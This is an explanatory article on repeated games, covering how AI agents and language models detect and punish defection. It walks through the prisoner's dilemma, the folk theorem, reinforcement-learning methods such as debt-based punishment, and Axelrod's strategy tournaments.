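# Detecting and punishing defection in repeated interactions between AI agents

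## The repeated dilemma and the agents that play it

In game theory, a repeated game is one where the same players face the same decision repeatedly, and each can see what the others did before. Each round is called a stage game. Repetition matters because a player harmed by another in one round can respond in a later one. A player defects when it gains at a partner's expense by departing from the cooperation the players expect of each other. Punishment is a later action that lowers the defector's payoff, taken only because the punisher detected the defection. Economists and political scientists use the theory to study competing firms that set prices and rival states that decide how much to spend on arms. It also applies to AI agents, meaning software that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, when they trade, share a resource or exchange services over many rounds.

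### A single encounter

Most of the research uses the prisoner's dilemma as its stage game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess.

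Two players, A and B, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives their payoffs in points, with A's first. These are the usual values, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in the 1980s.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each payoff has a customary letter. A player who defects against a cooperator gets T (temptation, 5), and the cooperator gets S (sucker, 0). Two cooperators get R (reward, 3) each, and two defectors get P (punishment, 1) each. The name "punishment" is a little misleading, because two players who never tried to cooperate also get P, even though neither is punishing the other.

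If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for A in both cases, so A does not need to predict B's choice or even assume that B is rational. The same holds for B. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Talking beforehand does not help unless their promises are binding, because defection is still better for each player whatever they have promised.

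Current language models mostly defect in single encounters, as this argument implies they should. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six language-model configurations on the prisoner's dilemma and three related games, with instructions to maximise their own points. In single encounters, the recent models defected consistently, in most cases every time, whether or not they reasoned at length before answering. Only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

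### Two rounds

Now suppose A and B play exactly two rounds, and both know this. A history is the record of what both players have done so far. It is empty before round one, and before round two there are four possible histories, one for each cell of the table. A strategy fixes an action, or a probability for each action, at every possible history, including those the strategy itself would never produce. Without randomization, a two-round strategy consists of five choices, one for round one and one for each of the four histories before round two, so there are 32 such strategies. With three rounds, there are more than two million.

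If both players cooperate in round one and then copy the other's previous move, each earns 3 + 3 = 6 over the two rounds. If A instead defects in round one, A earns 5, but B responds by defecting in round two, where A can then earn at most 1. A's total is therefore at most 6, so defecting early gains nothing. But if A cooperates in round one and defects in round two, A earns 3 + 5 = 8, because B has no round left in which to respond.

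A set of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only its own. The two copying plans are not a Nash equilibrium, since A gains 2 points by switching. Two plans to always defect are a Nash equilibrium, because a player who cooperates in some round while the other defects gets 0 instead of 1 in that round and nothing in return.

This test has a weakness, which is that it looks only at the histories the players actually reach. Let B always defect, and give A an odd plan: defect in round one, and in round two cooperate only if A itself cooperated in round one. That condition never comes true. Both players earn 2, neither can do better by changing alone, and the pair passes as a Nash equilibrium. Yet if A had cooperated in round one, by some slip, the plan would have A cooperate again with a partner certain to defect, for 0 points where defecting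 would earn 1. (The condition has to concern A's own past. Were A to cooperate in round two as a reward for B's earlier cooperation, B could give up 1 point in round one to gain 4 in round two, and unconditional defection would no longer be B's best plan.)

A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such cases because its strategies must form a Nash equilibrium from every possible history onward, including histories that play would never reach. In the two-round game, only unconditional defection by both players qualifies. Defection is the better action in round two whatever happened in round one. Actions in round one therefore cannot influence round two, so defection is the better action in round one too.

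Subgame perfection matters for punishment because players never have to carry out a threat that works. As long as everyone cooperates, the punishing part of each plan goes unused, and Nash equilibrium doesn't require the unused parts of a plan to be worth following. A player can therefore keep its partner cooperating with a threat that it would drop if the partner defected. Subgame perfection requires that carrying out the threat be worthwhile once the partner has defected.

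### What patient players can sustain

With no known last round, cooperation can become an equilibrium. The central result is the folk theorem, which got its name because game theorists knew it before anyone had published it. It depends on the minimum payoff that a player can guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1 point a round, because A gets at least that much by always defecting, and B can hold A to it by always defecting too. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that two sufficiently patient players can sustain, in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, practically any combination of average payoffs that the game allows and that gives each of them more than this minimum. With more than two players, the result needs a further technical condition. Players are patient in this sense when later rounds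 count nearly as much as the present one, either because the players care about them or because the interaction is very likely to continue.

The proof for cooperation is short, and Tewolde and colleagues use a version of it in their analysis of AI agents. Both players cooperate until someone defects, then both defect in every later round. Defecting is the best reply to a partner who will always defect, so neither player gains by abandoning the punishment. A player who defects first gains 2 points once (5 instead of 3) and then loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). If enough later rounds are likely, the expected loss is greater than the gain.

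The theorem allows many equilibria besides steady cooperation, which limits its use to anyone who wants cooperation. A and B might take turns defecting while the other cooperates, for an average of 2.5 points each, which is worse for both than steady cooperation. Or A could cooperate in every round and B in every second one, so that A averages 1.5 points and B averages 4. A still does better than the 1 point a round it would get if it stopped going along with this and B responded by defecting for ever. For patient players this is also an equilibrium, and B's regular defections don't violate what the players expect of each other.

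Tewolde and colleagues note that permanent mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. If each agent expects the other to defect whatever happens, neither gains by being the only one to cooperate. Repetition therefore permits cooperation without ensuring it. This fits their experiments, where the average payoff across all pairings of models and all four games was 0.07 in single encounters and 0.59 under repetition, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates. They ran each combination only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single pairing.

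Having so many equilibria also makes the agents' behaviour hard to interpret. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, showed that requiring perfect equilibrium rules out virtually no observable behaviour over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game. If a log of fifty rounds between two agents contains scattered defections, we cannot conclude from the log alone that either agent has departed from an equilibrium.

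### Fixed programs, trained agents and language models

The theory treats a strategy as given, but the agents in the experimental literature get their strategies in different ways. They also differ in how they keep track of the past.

A fixed program follows a rule that a person wrote before play began. Axelrod's tournaments in the early 1980s used such programs. Game theorists submitted them, and each one played hundreds of rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose its moves at random. *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), published in *Science*, uses the results of a computer tournament and a biological model to argue that cooperation based on reciprocity can start among defectors and resist invasion once established. Some programs need only enough memory for two internal states. They cooperate in one and defect in the other, and their author decides which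 combinations of moves make them switch. Other programs count the partner's defections or estimate how strongly the partner reacts to their moves. Anyone who reads a fixed program's code can work out in advance how it will respond to a defection.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives its payoff as a reward signal, and has its parameters adjusted by a learning algorithm so that actions that led to higher returns become more likely. Nobody programs its response to defection, so if it learns to punish, it does so because punishing raised its returns against the partners it met in training. What it can remember depends on its design. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several designs that researchers trained against a public library of some 230 strategies: a table that assigns an action to each pattern of recent moves, a small neural network, and a machine with a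 few internal states whose transitions the algorithm learns. Some did very well, and a trained network that chooses its moves with learned probabilities would have beaten the winner of either of Axelrod's tournaments. It is hard to calculate how such an agent would act at a given point in a game, so researchers have to play it against many partners and count how often it retaliates. Its behavior also reflects the library, which contains the strategies people happened to submit and is not a representative sample of possible partners.

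Language models were not built to play this game. They read a description of the situation and choose an action. For the repeated games, Tewolde and colleagues wrote the payoffs into the prompt and named the actions A0 and A1 so that the models would not recognize the game from familiar labels. They told each model that its partner would see its actions in later rounds and that there was an 80% chance of another round. They also listed what each player had done in the last three rounds. Five of the six configurations reasoned in writing before answering, and the sixth answered directly. Each answer gave a percentage for each action, and the experimenters' software used these percentages to choose the move at random.

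Such an agent's past is text in its prompt, and whoever assembles the prompt decides how much of it to keep. With a window of three rounds, a defection in round one is gone from the record by round five and can affect the model's choice only through the later moves it provoked. The theoretical result is also weaker with the shortened record, since Tewolde and colleagues obtain their result on cooperation only for Nash equilibrium, not for subgame-perfect equilibrium. The model works out its response anew each round, drawing on what it learned in training. When the researchers had another model classify the written reasoning, the most common justifications were self-interest and equilibrium play, though a written justification may not be what produced the choice.

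The categories overlap somewhat. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, and a language model can write a fixed program and let it play. But unlike fixed programs and purpose-trained agents, which have to be built for a particular game, a language model can play a new game as soon as someone describes it.

### What a response to defection requires

For any kind of agent, the prospect of punishment deters a partner from defecting only if the agent would notice the defection, have later rounds in which to punish it, and have a reason to do so.

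In a classical tournament, noticing defection is trivial because the software gives each program its partner's last move. A language model that sees the move only as "A1" has to infer from the payoffs that A1 was the harmful choice. Outside the laboratory, an agent may not see a list of moves at all, only a late delivery or a worse price than expected.

Future punishment can fail to deter defection even without a known last round. The interaction may be unlikely to continue, or the partner may move on to somebody else, and in either case the defector keeps most of the gain.

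The condition that is easiest to overlook is that an agent needs a reason to respond to defection. A player who expects its partner to keep defecting should defect too, since that earns 1 a round instead of 0. But if the partner defected once and would return to cooperation if left alone, ignoring the defection would earn 3 a round, while retaliating might start a long exchange of defections that lowers both players' payoffs. An agent that decides how to respond only after the defection may therefore prefer to do nothing, and a partner that can foresee this can defect with little risk of punishment.

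## Recognising defection when no action is labelled as one

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can tell from its partner's last move whether the partner defected. Most environments have no action labelled as defection. In Coins, a game that researchers use to train agents, a red and a blue player move around a small grid on which red and blue coins appear. A player earns 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The only actions are steps up, down, left and right, and none of them is a defection in itself. A player that steps left may be heading for the other player's coin or for one of its own.

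### Departures from a cooperative policy

When no action is labelled as defection, an agent needs a cooperative policy to compare its partner's conduct with. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a strategy. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) uses the pair of policies that maximises the sum of both players' payoffs. In the game Coins, each player following these policies collects only coins of its own colour. A partner defects when it departs from its cooperative policy in a way that raises its own expected payoff, assuming that both players go back to cooperating afterwards.

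This definition implies that defection harms the agent, although it doesn't mention harm. The cooperative policies give the highest possible total payoff, so if the partner gains by departing from them, the agent must lose at least as much. In the prisoner's dilemma, the defector gains 2 points and the cooperator loses 3.

Partial cooperation is harder to classify. For example, a player might leave most of its partner's coins alone but take one in ten. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) treats cooperativeness as a matter of degree and sets two thresholds on a continuous measure, such as how aggressively a policy behaves. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperation, those above the upper one count as defection, and those in between count as neither. The researcher chooses the thresholds, so two agents given different ones can classify the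 same conduct differently.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, measure how cooperative a partner is instead of drawing a line between cooperation and defection. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that in a matrix game, an agent that can see its partner's actions can count how often the partner cooperates. For richer games, Wang and colleagues trained one cooperative and one selfish policy, mixed them in different proportions to get policies in between, and trained a neural network to estimate how cooperative a partner is from its moves. Their agent then plays a policy slightly more cooperative than its estimate of the partner's. The estimates only rank partners, so one that scores 0.6 is more cooperative than one that scores 0.3, but not necessarily twice as cooperative.

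An agent can also mistake inability for refusal. A partner that leaves no coins for others may have had none to leave. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore distinguishes the most each agent could contribute from what it currently contributes. In the paper's coin game, this maximum depends on how likely each kind of coin is to appear. Agents that had to estimate the maximum during play did better than mutual defection, but far worse than agents given the correct value. The definition based on gain helps a little with clumsy partners, since a player that misses its own coins gains nothing and so isn't counted as defecting. But an agent that overestimates what its partner can do will mistake a failure to help for a decision to save effort.

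Retaliation, taken on its own, meets the definition of defection. If B takes A's coins after A took B's, B is departing from the cooperative policy and gaining by it. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by including punishment in its definition of a norm. A norm consists of the policies that comply with it, the policies for punishing deviations, and the rules by which each player judges whether a deviation has happened. B's retaliation then complies with the norm as long as A really did deviate. But each player judges by what it has observed, so if B punishes A for something A doesn't know it did, A will see the punishment as unprovoked theft.

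### Measuring the partner's gain

Lerer and Peysakhovich turned their definition into a test for an agent that meets an unknown partner and plays one long game with it. Before the game, the agent learns two policies by playing against a copy of itself. It learns the cooperative policy when both copies receive the sum of the two payoffs as their reward, and a selfish policy when each copy receives only its own. During the game, it starts out cooperating and goes through these steps after each of the partner's actions:

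1. It compares the action with the one the cooperative policy recommends. If they match, the partner's gain is 0.
2. If they differ, the agent simulates many continuations of the game. Half begin with the partner's actual action and half with the recommended one, and in all of them both players cooperate from then on. The difference in the partner's average total payoff is its estimated gain.
3. The agent adds this gain to a running debt.
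4. When the debt exceeds a fixed threshold, the agent resets it to zero and plays the selfish policy for a number of turns. It uses further simulations to choose the number, so that the punishment costs the partner more than the debt multiplied by a constant greater than 1.
5. After those turns, it goes back to cooperating.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each defection against a cooperator adds 2 points to the debt, and the partner loses 2 points in each round of mutual defection. With a threshold of 1 and a multiplier of 1.5, a single defection triggers the punishment, which must take more than 3 points from the partner and therefore lasts two rounds. With a threshold of 3, the agent tolerates the first defection. A second one brings the debt to 4, and the punishment must take more than 6 points, so it lasts four rounds. The higher threshold makes the agent less likely to punish a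 partner over an estimation error, but it also lets a partner defect once without being punished.

The agent adds to the debt only while it is cooperating, so a partner that defends itself during a punishment doesn't incur new debt. But if the partner uses the same test and wrongly starts punishing, the agent is still cooperating and will record the punishment as a series of defections.

In Coins, such mistakes can't have lowered scores much, because two agents using the debt test averaged 63 points each, compared with 68 for two unconditional cooperators. A defector averaged 109 points against an unconditional cooperator but only 32 against an agent using the debt test. A cooperator averaged 65 against that agent, so partners did much better by cooperating with it. The test didn't fully protect the agent, which averaged −14 against a defector, compared with 2 for mutual defection.

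Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried a stricter agent that defected forever once its partner took any action other than the recommended one. Paired with a copy of itself, it averaged 2 points, as if both had defected from the start. Separately trained cooperators may take different routes to the same coins, and this agent treated every difference as a defection. Under the debt test, a different route that gives the partner no advantage adds nothing to the debt on average.

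To run the debt test, an agent has to see its partner's actions, know its partner's payoffs and be able to simulate the game. Learning to predict the gains would take less computation than simulating them, but cooperative policies never take the partner's coins, so their games contain no thefts to learn from. Lerer and Peysakhovich had to add a round of training with selfish and random moves before the predictions became good enough. When Stastny and colleagues reused the simulation method, long simulations made the estimated gains vary so much that agents detected defections that hadn't happened. They therefore compared only immediate rewards, which reduces the noise but would miss gains that arrive later.

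### Judging by one's own reward

Sometimes an agent cannot see any of its partner's actions. In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) built a game called Fishery, in which two players live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see across it. Fish appear at random and mature as they swim to the other side. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so cooperative players let young fish swim across to the other player.

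Peysakhovich and Lerer's agent tracks only its own total reward. It simulates games between two cooperators and games in which it cooperates while its partner defects, then uses the results to set a threshold for each moment of the game. In Fishery, the threshold was near the tenth percentile of an agent's total reward with a cooperator, shifted slightly towards its average total with a defector. The agent cooperates while its total is above the threshold and plays the selfish policy while it is below. A higher threshold catches more defectors but also punishes more cooperators. A partner that has defected can restore cooperation sooner by letting the agent earn extra reward, which they call "giving flowers to apologize".

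This strategy provably works in the long run if the average reward from any pair of policies settles at a fixed rate wherever the game starts. A cooperative partner then earns the full rate for mutual cooperation, while a partner that keeps the agent's average reward below the threshold earns no more than the rate for mutual defection.

Over shorter periods, bad luck can make a cooperator look like a defector. Peysakhovich and Lerer give the example of a player who divides a sum of money by choosing one of two dice. The fair die usually produces an equal split and the unfair die usually doesn't. If the fair die produces an unequal split one time in ten, an agent that judges by the outcome will count a partner that always chooses it as a defector in a tenth of the rounds. An agent that compares the expected payoffs of the two dice will not. In Fishery, a spell with few fish could also make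 a cooperator look like a defector.

Defection can also go unnoticed when its harm depends on chance. In a version of the video game Pong, a player earns 1 point by scoring and its opponent loses 2, so cooperative players hit the ball gently back and forth. In the risky version, the opponent has a 10% chance of losing 20 points and otherwise loses nothing. The expected loss is the same, but after a defector has scored five times, there is still a 59% chance that its partner has lost nothing. The table gives average results from Peysakhovich and Lerer. "Safety" is an agent's score against a defector minus its score when both defect. "Incentive" is how much more the partner earns by always cooperating with the agent than by always defecting.

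| Agent | Safety, Pong | Incentive, Pong | Safety, risky Pong | Incentive, risky Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | −18.4 | −12.3 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Uses the debt test | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |
| Judges by its own reward | −4.6 | 3.3 | −12.2 | −5.7 |

In ordinary Pong, judging a partner by one's own reward worked as well as the debt test and needed much less computation. It failed in risky Pong with games of 1,000 time steps, where partners earned 5.7 points more by defecting. Luck would have more time to average out in longer games. Peysakhovich and Lerer concluded that agents will have to combine evidence about actions with evidence about outcomes.

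In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) objected that both methods switch between just two policies. They instead measured a partner's "niceness", which is how much the partner's action changes the agent's own expected future reward, compared with what the partner usually does in that situation. The agent adds up these effects, giving older ones less weight, and tries to be as nice as its partner. It doesn't need to know the partner's payoffs or have a cooperative policy in advance, but its baseline is the partner's usual behaviour, which shifts if the partner becomes greedier. The method also requires both players to have the same actions and payoffs. In Coins, it produced more cooperation than purely selfish learning but not the near-perfect cooperation of the debt test, although Eccles and colleagues had rebuilt the game and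 so didn't compare the numbers directly. For language models, *SODE* (2026) measures recognition from behaviour, as the difference between a model's cooperation rates with generous and with extortionate partners.

### Different ideas of a fair split

The debt test assumes that there is only one cooperative way to divide the gains. Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge this and leave the problem of choosing among several ways to later work. Stastny and colleagues examine what happens when the assumption fails, for instance because two companies train their agents separately and each builds in its own idea of fairness.

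Their simplest example is a repeated game in which two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 points and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. An agent that maximises the total will choose B. An agent that cares most about the worse-off player will choose S. A shared coin toss would average 3 and 1.5 points, which gives the highest product of the two payoffs, another common standard of fairness. All three standards are reasonable, but if one agent insists on B and the other on S, both get nothing. Neither is defecting, since neither can gain by failing to match the other.

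In a modified Coins game, disagreement about which policy was cooperative led to punishment. Two coins appear at a time. Both players must step on one together to collect it, and only one particular player can collect the other. Always taking the shared coin gives the highest total but benefits one player more. An agent that dislikes inequality therefore sometimes lets the worse-off player take the individual coin. An agent that maximises the total sees its partner gain by departing from what it considers the cooperative policy, so it punishes the partner under the debt test.

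Stastny and colleagues scored the results on a scale where 0 is a complete failure to cooperate and 1 is the best result by at least one of the two standards. Separately trained agents scored 0.82 when both maximised the total and 0.95 when both disliked inequality. When the two agents had different standards, they scored 0.12 with the roles assigned one way and 0.92 with them reversed. This is probably because agents clash only when the worse-off player wants more than its partner thinks fair. If the better-off player is the one that dislikes inequality, it offers more than its partner expects.

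They also proved how badly this can end in the special case where the choices and payoffs are the same in every round and the agents can meet each standard without randomising. Suppose each agent follows its own idea of a fair split until the other departs from it, then punishes for ever. If each agent's preferred split gives it more than the minimum its partner could hold it to, both eventually punish, and from then on neither gets more than its own minimum.

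The proposed remedy is to give the agent a set of acceptable standards. Before it looks for defection, the agent checks whether its partner is following a different standard from the set. If so, the agent switches to a new standard drawn at random. It punishes only conduct that fits no standard in the set. The pairing that had scored 0.12 scored 0.69 when the inequality-averse agent used this method and 0.91 when the other agent used it. In the B-and-S game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no standard in common.

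Flexible agents are easier to exploit, because a partner that accepts only its own favourite standard will get it. Stastny and colleagues show that this is hard to avoid. If each agent plays an equilibrium policy for its own standard, then when agents with different standards meet, neither can earn more than the lower of the two payoffs those standards would give it. In the B-and-S game, the limit is 2 points a round for the first player and 1 for the second. An agent that earns more than its limit is no longer playing an equilibrium policy, so partners can exploit it. The remedy also depends on people listing the acceptable standards in advance and on each agent knowing the other's payoffs. Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents might instead deliberate together about which principles to use.

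### Finding the defector in a group

An agent with a single partner at least knows whom to suspect. Suppose instead that four agents have agreed to put 10 units each into a shared pool every round, and each sees only the total. If the total is 30, an agent that contributed its share knows that the others fell short by 10 units between them, but not which of them contributed less. It could withhold its own contribution in the next round, but this would also hurt the honest contributors, and to them it would look like another defection.

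Cooperation in a circle causes a similar confusion. If A helps B, B helps C and C helps A, then A can answer a defection by C only by withholding help from B, who did nothing wrong. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* includes such circles in its tests. When its agents had to estimate how much the others were currently cooperating, they struggled to protect themselves and to give the others a reason to cooperate.

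Berwanger and Ramanujam (2017), in *Deviator Detection under Imperfect Monitoring*, ask when a group can identify a player that departs from an agreed plan. They require the deviator's identity to become common knowledge among the other players, meaning that each of them knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without limit. The group needs common knowledge because it has to punish together, and a player that starts punishing before the others know the reason would look like a deviator itself.

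One example is a network of devices that can either beep or stay silent in each round. A silent device can tell whether at least one of its neighbours beeped, but not which one. For the others to identify any deviator, at least two devices must detect the deviation, and information about it must be able to reach every other device by two separate paths. If only one device detected it, or there were only one path, the rest of the network would depend on a single device that might itself be the deviator.

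Berwanger and Ramanujam prove that no algorithm can decide, for every game in which the state may be hidden from the players, whether a plan exists that exposes every possible deviator. In their proof, two players can identify the deviator only by steering the game together, without seeing its state, to a point where the deviator's name is revealed. Computer scientists already knew that no algorithm can decide in general whether two players can coordinate in this way. Detection may still be possible in a particular game, and people may be able to prove that it is.

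If the players always know the state and only the actions are hidden, an algorithm can decide whether a plan exists and, if so, construct one with finite-memory strategies. This covers ordinary repeated games, which have just one state, even if each player receives private observations. The problem is solvable because the only hidden fact that matters is which player deviated, if any did. There are finitely many candidates, and the players' uncertainty about them can only shrink. The algorithm tracks which candidates each player still considers possible and what the players know about each other's knowledge. It then treats these states of knowledge as positions in a game that everyone can see, which standard methods can solve.

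In the pool example, no plan will work. After withholding its share once, the culprit can act exactly as an honest contributor would in every later round, so the others will see the same totals whichever agent withheld. The agents would need another signal, such as a record of individual contributions.

The proof assumes that only one player deviates and that a given set of actions always produces the same observations. If signals are noisy, a group has to identify deviators statistically. The method also counts every departure from the plan as a deviation, even if the player gains nothing by it. It therefore suits agents that follow an exact protocol better than agents trained separately. In Coins, harmless differences between separately trained agents were enough to make the strict agents defect for ever.

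## Strategies that answer defection

An agent that detects a defection needs a rule for how to respond. Researchers have compared such rules mostly in the plain prisoner's dilemma, where each player sees the other's last move correctly and always makes the move it intends. Detection is then no problem, so any difference in results comes from how the agents respond.

### One defection, five responses

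Five rules recur in the literature. All of them start by cooperating and continue for as long as the partner cooperates, so they differ only in how they respond to a defection:

- Grim trigger defects in every round after the partner's first defection.
- Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move.
- Tit-for-two-tats defects only if the partner defected in both of the last two rounds.
- Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its own last move if that earned 5 or 3 points, and changes it if it earned 1 or 0.
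- Forgiver defects if it cooperated in the last round while the partner defected, and otherwise cooperates. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, found one of their models using it.

In the second and third columns of the table, the partner defects in round three and cooperates in the other five rounds. These columns show each strategy's moves (C for cooperate, D for defect) and both players' total points, with the strategy's own first. In the last two columns, the partner also defects in round four.

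| Strategy | Moves, one defection | Points | Moves, two defections | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | C C C D D D | 21, 11 | C C C D D D | 17, 12 |
| Tit-for-tat | C C C D C C | 17, 17 | C C C D D C | 15, 15 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | C C C C C C | 15, 20 | C C C C D C | 14, 19 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C C C D D D | 21, 11 | C C C D C C | 13, 18 |
| Forgiver | C C C D C C | 17, 17 | C C C D C C | 13, 18 |

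The partner would have earned 18 points by cooperating throughout. If it defects once, it earns 1 point less against tit-for-tat or Forgiver, 7 less against grim trigger, and 2 more against tit-for-two-tats.

Win-stay, lose-shift is unusual because a partner that has defected once does better to defect again than to cooperate. If the partner cooperates in the next round, win-stay, lose-shift defects, earns 5 points, and so keeps defecting. It returns to cooperation only after a round in which both players defect, because that is the only time defecting earns it a bad payoff. Defecting a second time therefore brings the partner's total back to 18.

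The rules also differ in how well they protect an agent from a partner that never cooperates. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger lose only the first round to such a partner, then defect in every later round. Win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver try cooperation again after each round of mutual defection, so they cooperate every second round. The defector then earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, an average of 3 points per round, which is what it would have earned by cooperating.

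### Describing a strategy with five numbers

Four of the five rules depend only on the previous round, and game theorists call these memory-one strategies. We can write each as five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In the table, the first letter of each outcome is the player's own move and the second is the partner's, so CD means that the player cooperated and the partner defected.

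| Strategy | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Grim trigger fits this memory-one format, although it seems to need a long memory, because once it has defected, it can keep defecting based on its own last move. Tit-for-two-tats doesn't fit, because it depends on the partner's last two moves. Probabilities between 0 and 1 allow partial forgiveness. Generous tit-for-tat, for example, sometimes cooperates after the partner defects (CD and DD).

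Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that in an indefinitely repeated game, a partner gains no advantage over a memory-one player by having a longer memory. For any strategy the partner uses, some memory-one strategy would produce the same average scores against this player. Testing a memory-one strategy against other memory-one strategies is therefore enough to find the best and worst average scores it can get.

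### Partners and rivals

Strategies can also be sorted by the results they guarantee. Pal and colleagues call a strategy a partner if it cooperates fully with a copy of itself and forms a Nash equilibrium with that copy. A rival never earns less than its opponent, whoever the opponent is. Most memory-one strategies are neither.

Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, use a slightly stricter definition of a partner. The strategy must never defect first, and whenever it averages less than 3 points a round, its opponent must too. No opponent can gain by refusing to cooperate with it. Two opponents are enough to test whether a memory-one strategy that never defects first is a partner. One always defects. The other defects in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and cooperates after every other outcome, which tests whether occasional defection brings a gain. If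 both average less than 3 points, so does every other opponent that departs from full cooperation.

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger pass this test if the game is likely enough to continue. Tit-for-two-tats fails because an opponent that defects every second round never triggers retaliation and averages 4 points. Against both win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver, a constant defector averages exactly 3 points in an endless game, so the two strategies are partners by the looser definition but not the stricter one. If the game may end, the defector does slightly better than a cooperator because it gets its 5 points before its 1 point. With these payoffs, neither strategy is then a partner by either definition.

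Hilbe and colleagues also proved that if any memory-one strategy is a partner in a given prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger is one too. The harshest response is therefore at least as good a deterrent as any other, provided that nobody makes a mistake.

A rival never cooperates in the first round, because an opponent that defected in that round would get ahead, and the rival might never catch up. For the same reason, it never cooperates after mutual defection. Always defecting is the simplest example. Two rivals that meet will defect in every round and earn 1 point each per round. A strategy can't be both a partner and a rival in a game that may end, because partners have to cooperate in the first round. In an endless game, the first round has no effect on the average payoff, so a strategy can be both. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) reports a computer search of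 strategies that remember three rounds, which found that a tiny fraction have both properties.

### Axelrod's tournaments

These classifications cover what a strategy guarantees, but not how many points it will earn against a particular set of opponents. Axelrod tried to measure that with tournaments. For the first, he invited researchers who had published on the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs. He received 14 and added one that moved at random. Each match lasted 200 rounds, and he ranked the programs by total points, not by matches won. Two programs that always cooperated would score 600 points each in their match, and two that always defected would score 200 each.

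Tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won Axelrod's tournament with an average of 504 points per match. The top eight places all went to programs that Axelrod called "nice" because they didn't defect first. The eighth averaged 472 points and the ninth only 401. Nice programs earned close to 600 points from each other, so their order depended mostly on how they scored against the other programs. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) point out in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* that two of those other programs had the most influence on the order. Axelrod called these two kingmakers. Tit-for-tat scored 597 against both, while the runner-up, by Tideman and Chieruzzi, scored 601 against one but only 310 against the other.

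The published scores also show the effect of a known ending. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program beat tit-for-tat by 600 to 595, the result it would get by cooperating for 198 rounds and defecting in the last two. Tit-for-tat could answer the first defection in the final round, but had no round left to answer the second.

For the second tournament, Axelrod opened the competition to the public, gave entrants an analysis of the first, and no longer told them how long each match would be. The field grew to 63 programs, and tit-for-tat won again. Under the announced rules, a match had a 0.346% chance of ending after each move, which gives a median length of about 200 rounds. Axelrod instead drew five match lengths in advance and used them for every pair. His report lists only four of them (63, 77, 151 and 308 rounds). In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight,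 Campbell and colleagues (2025) calculated from the reported average that the fifth was probably 156.

Many of the programs in Axelrod's second tournament make random choices, so the winner can change from run to run. Knight and colleagues recovered the original Fortran programs and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs. Most of the others went to Otto Borufsen's program, which had come third in the original. It plays much like tit-for-tat but can escape from repeated mutual or alternating defection. Every 25 rounds it also checks whether the opponent seems to be playing at random or defecting most of the time, and if so, it switches to defection.

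### How much depends on the field

A more serious objection is that a tournament ranks strategies only against its own entrants and by its own scoring. Rapoport and colleagues tested this with the scores from the first tournament. They split the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way and had the winners of the three groups play a final. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these tournaments, while Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30%. When they ranked the programs by matches won, tit-for-tat came last with none, because it defects only after its opponent has defected and so can tie with its opponent but never outscore it.

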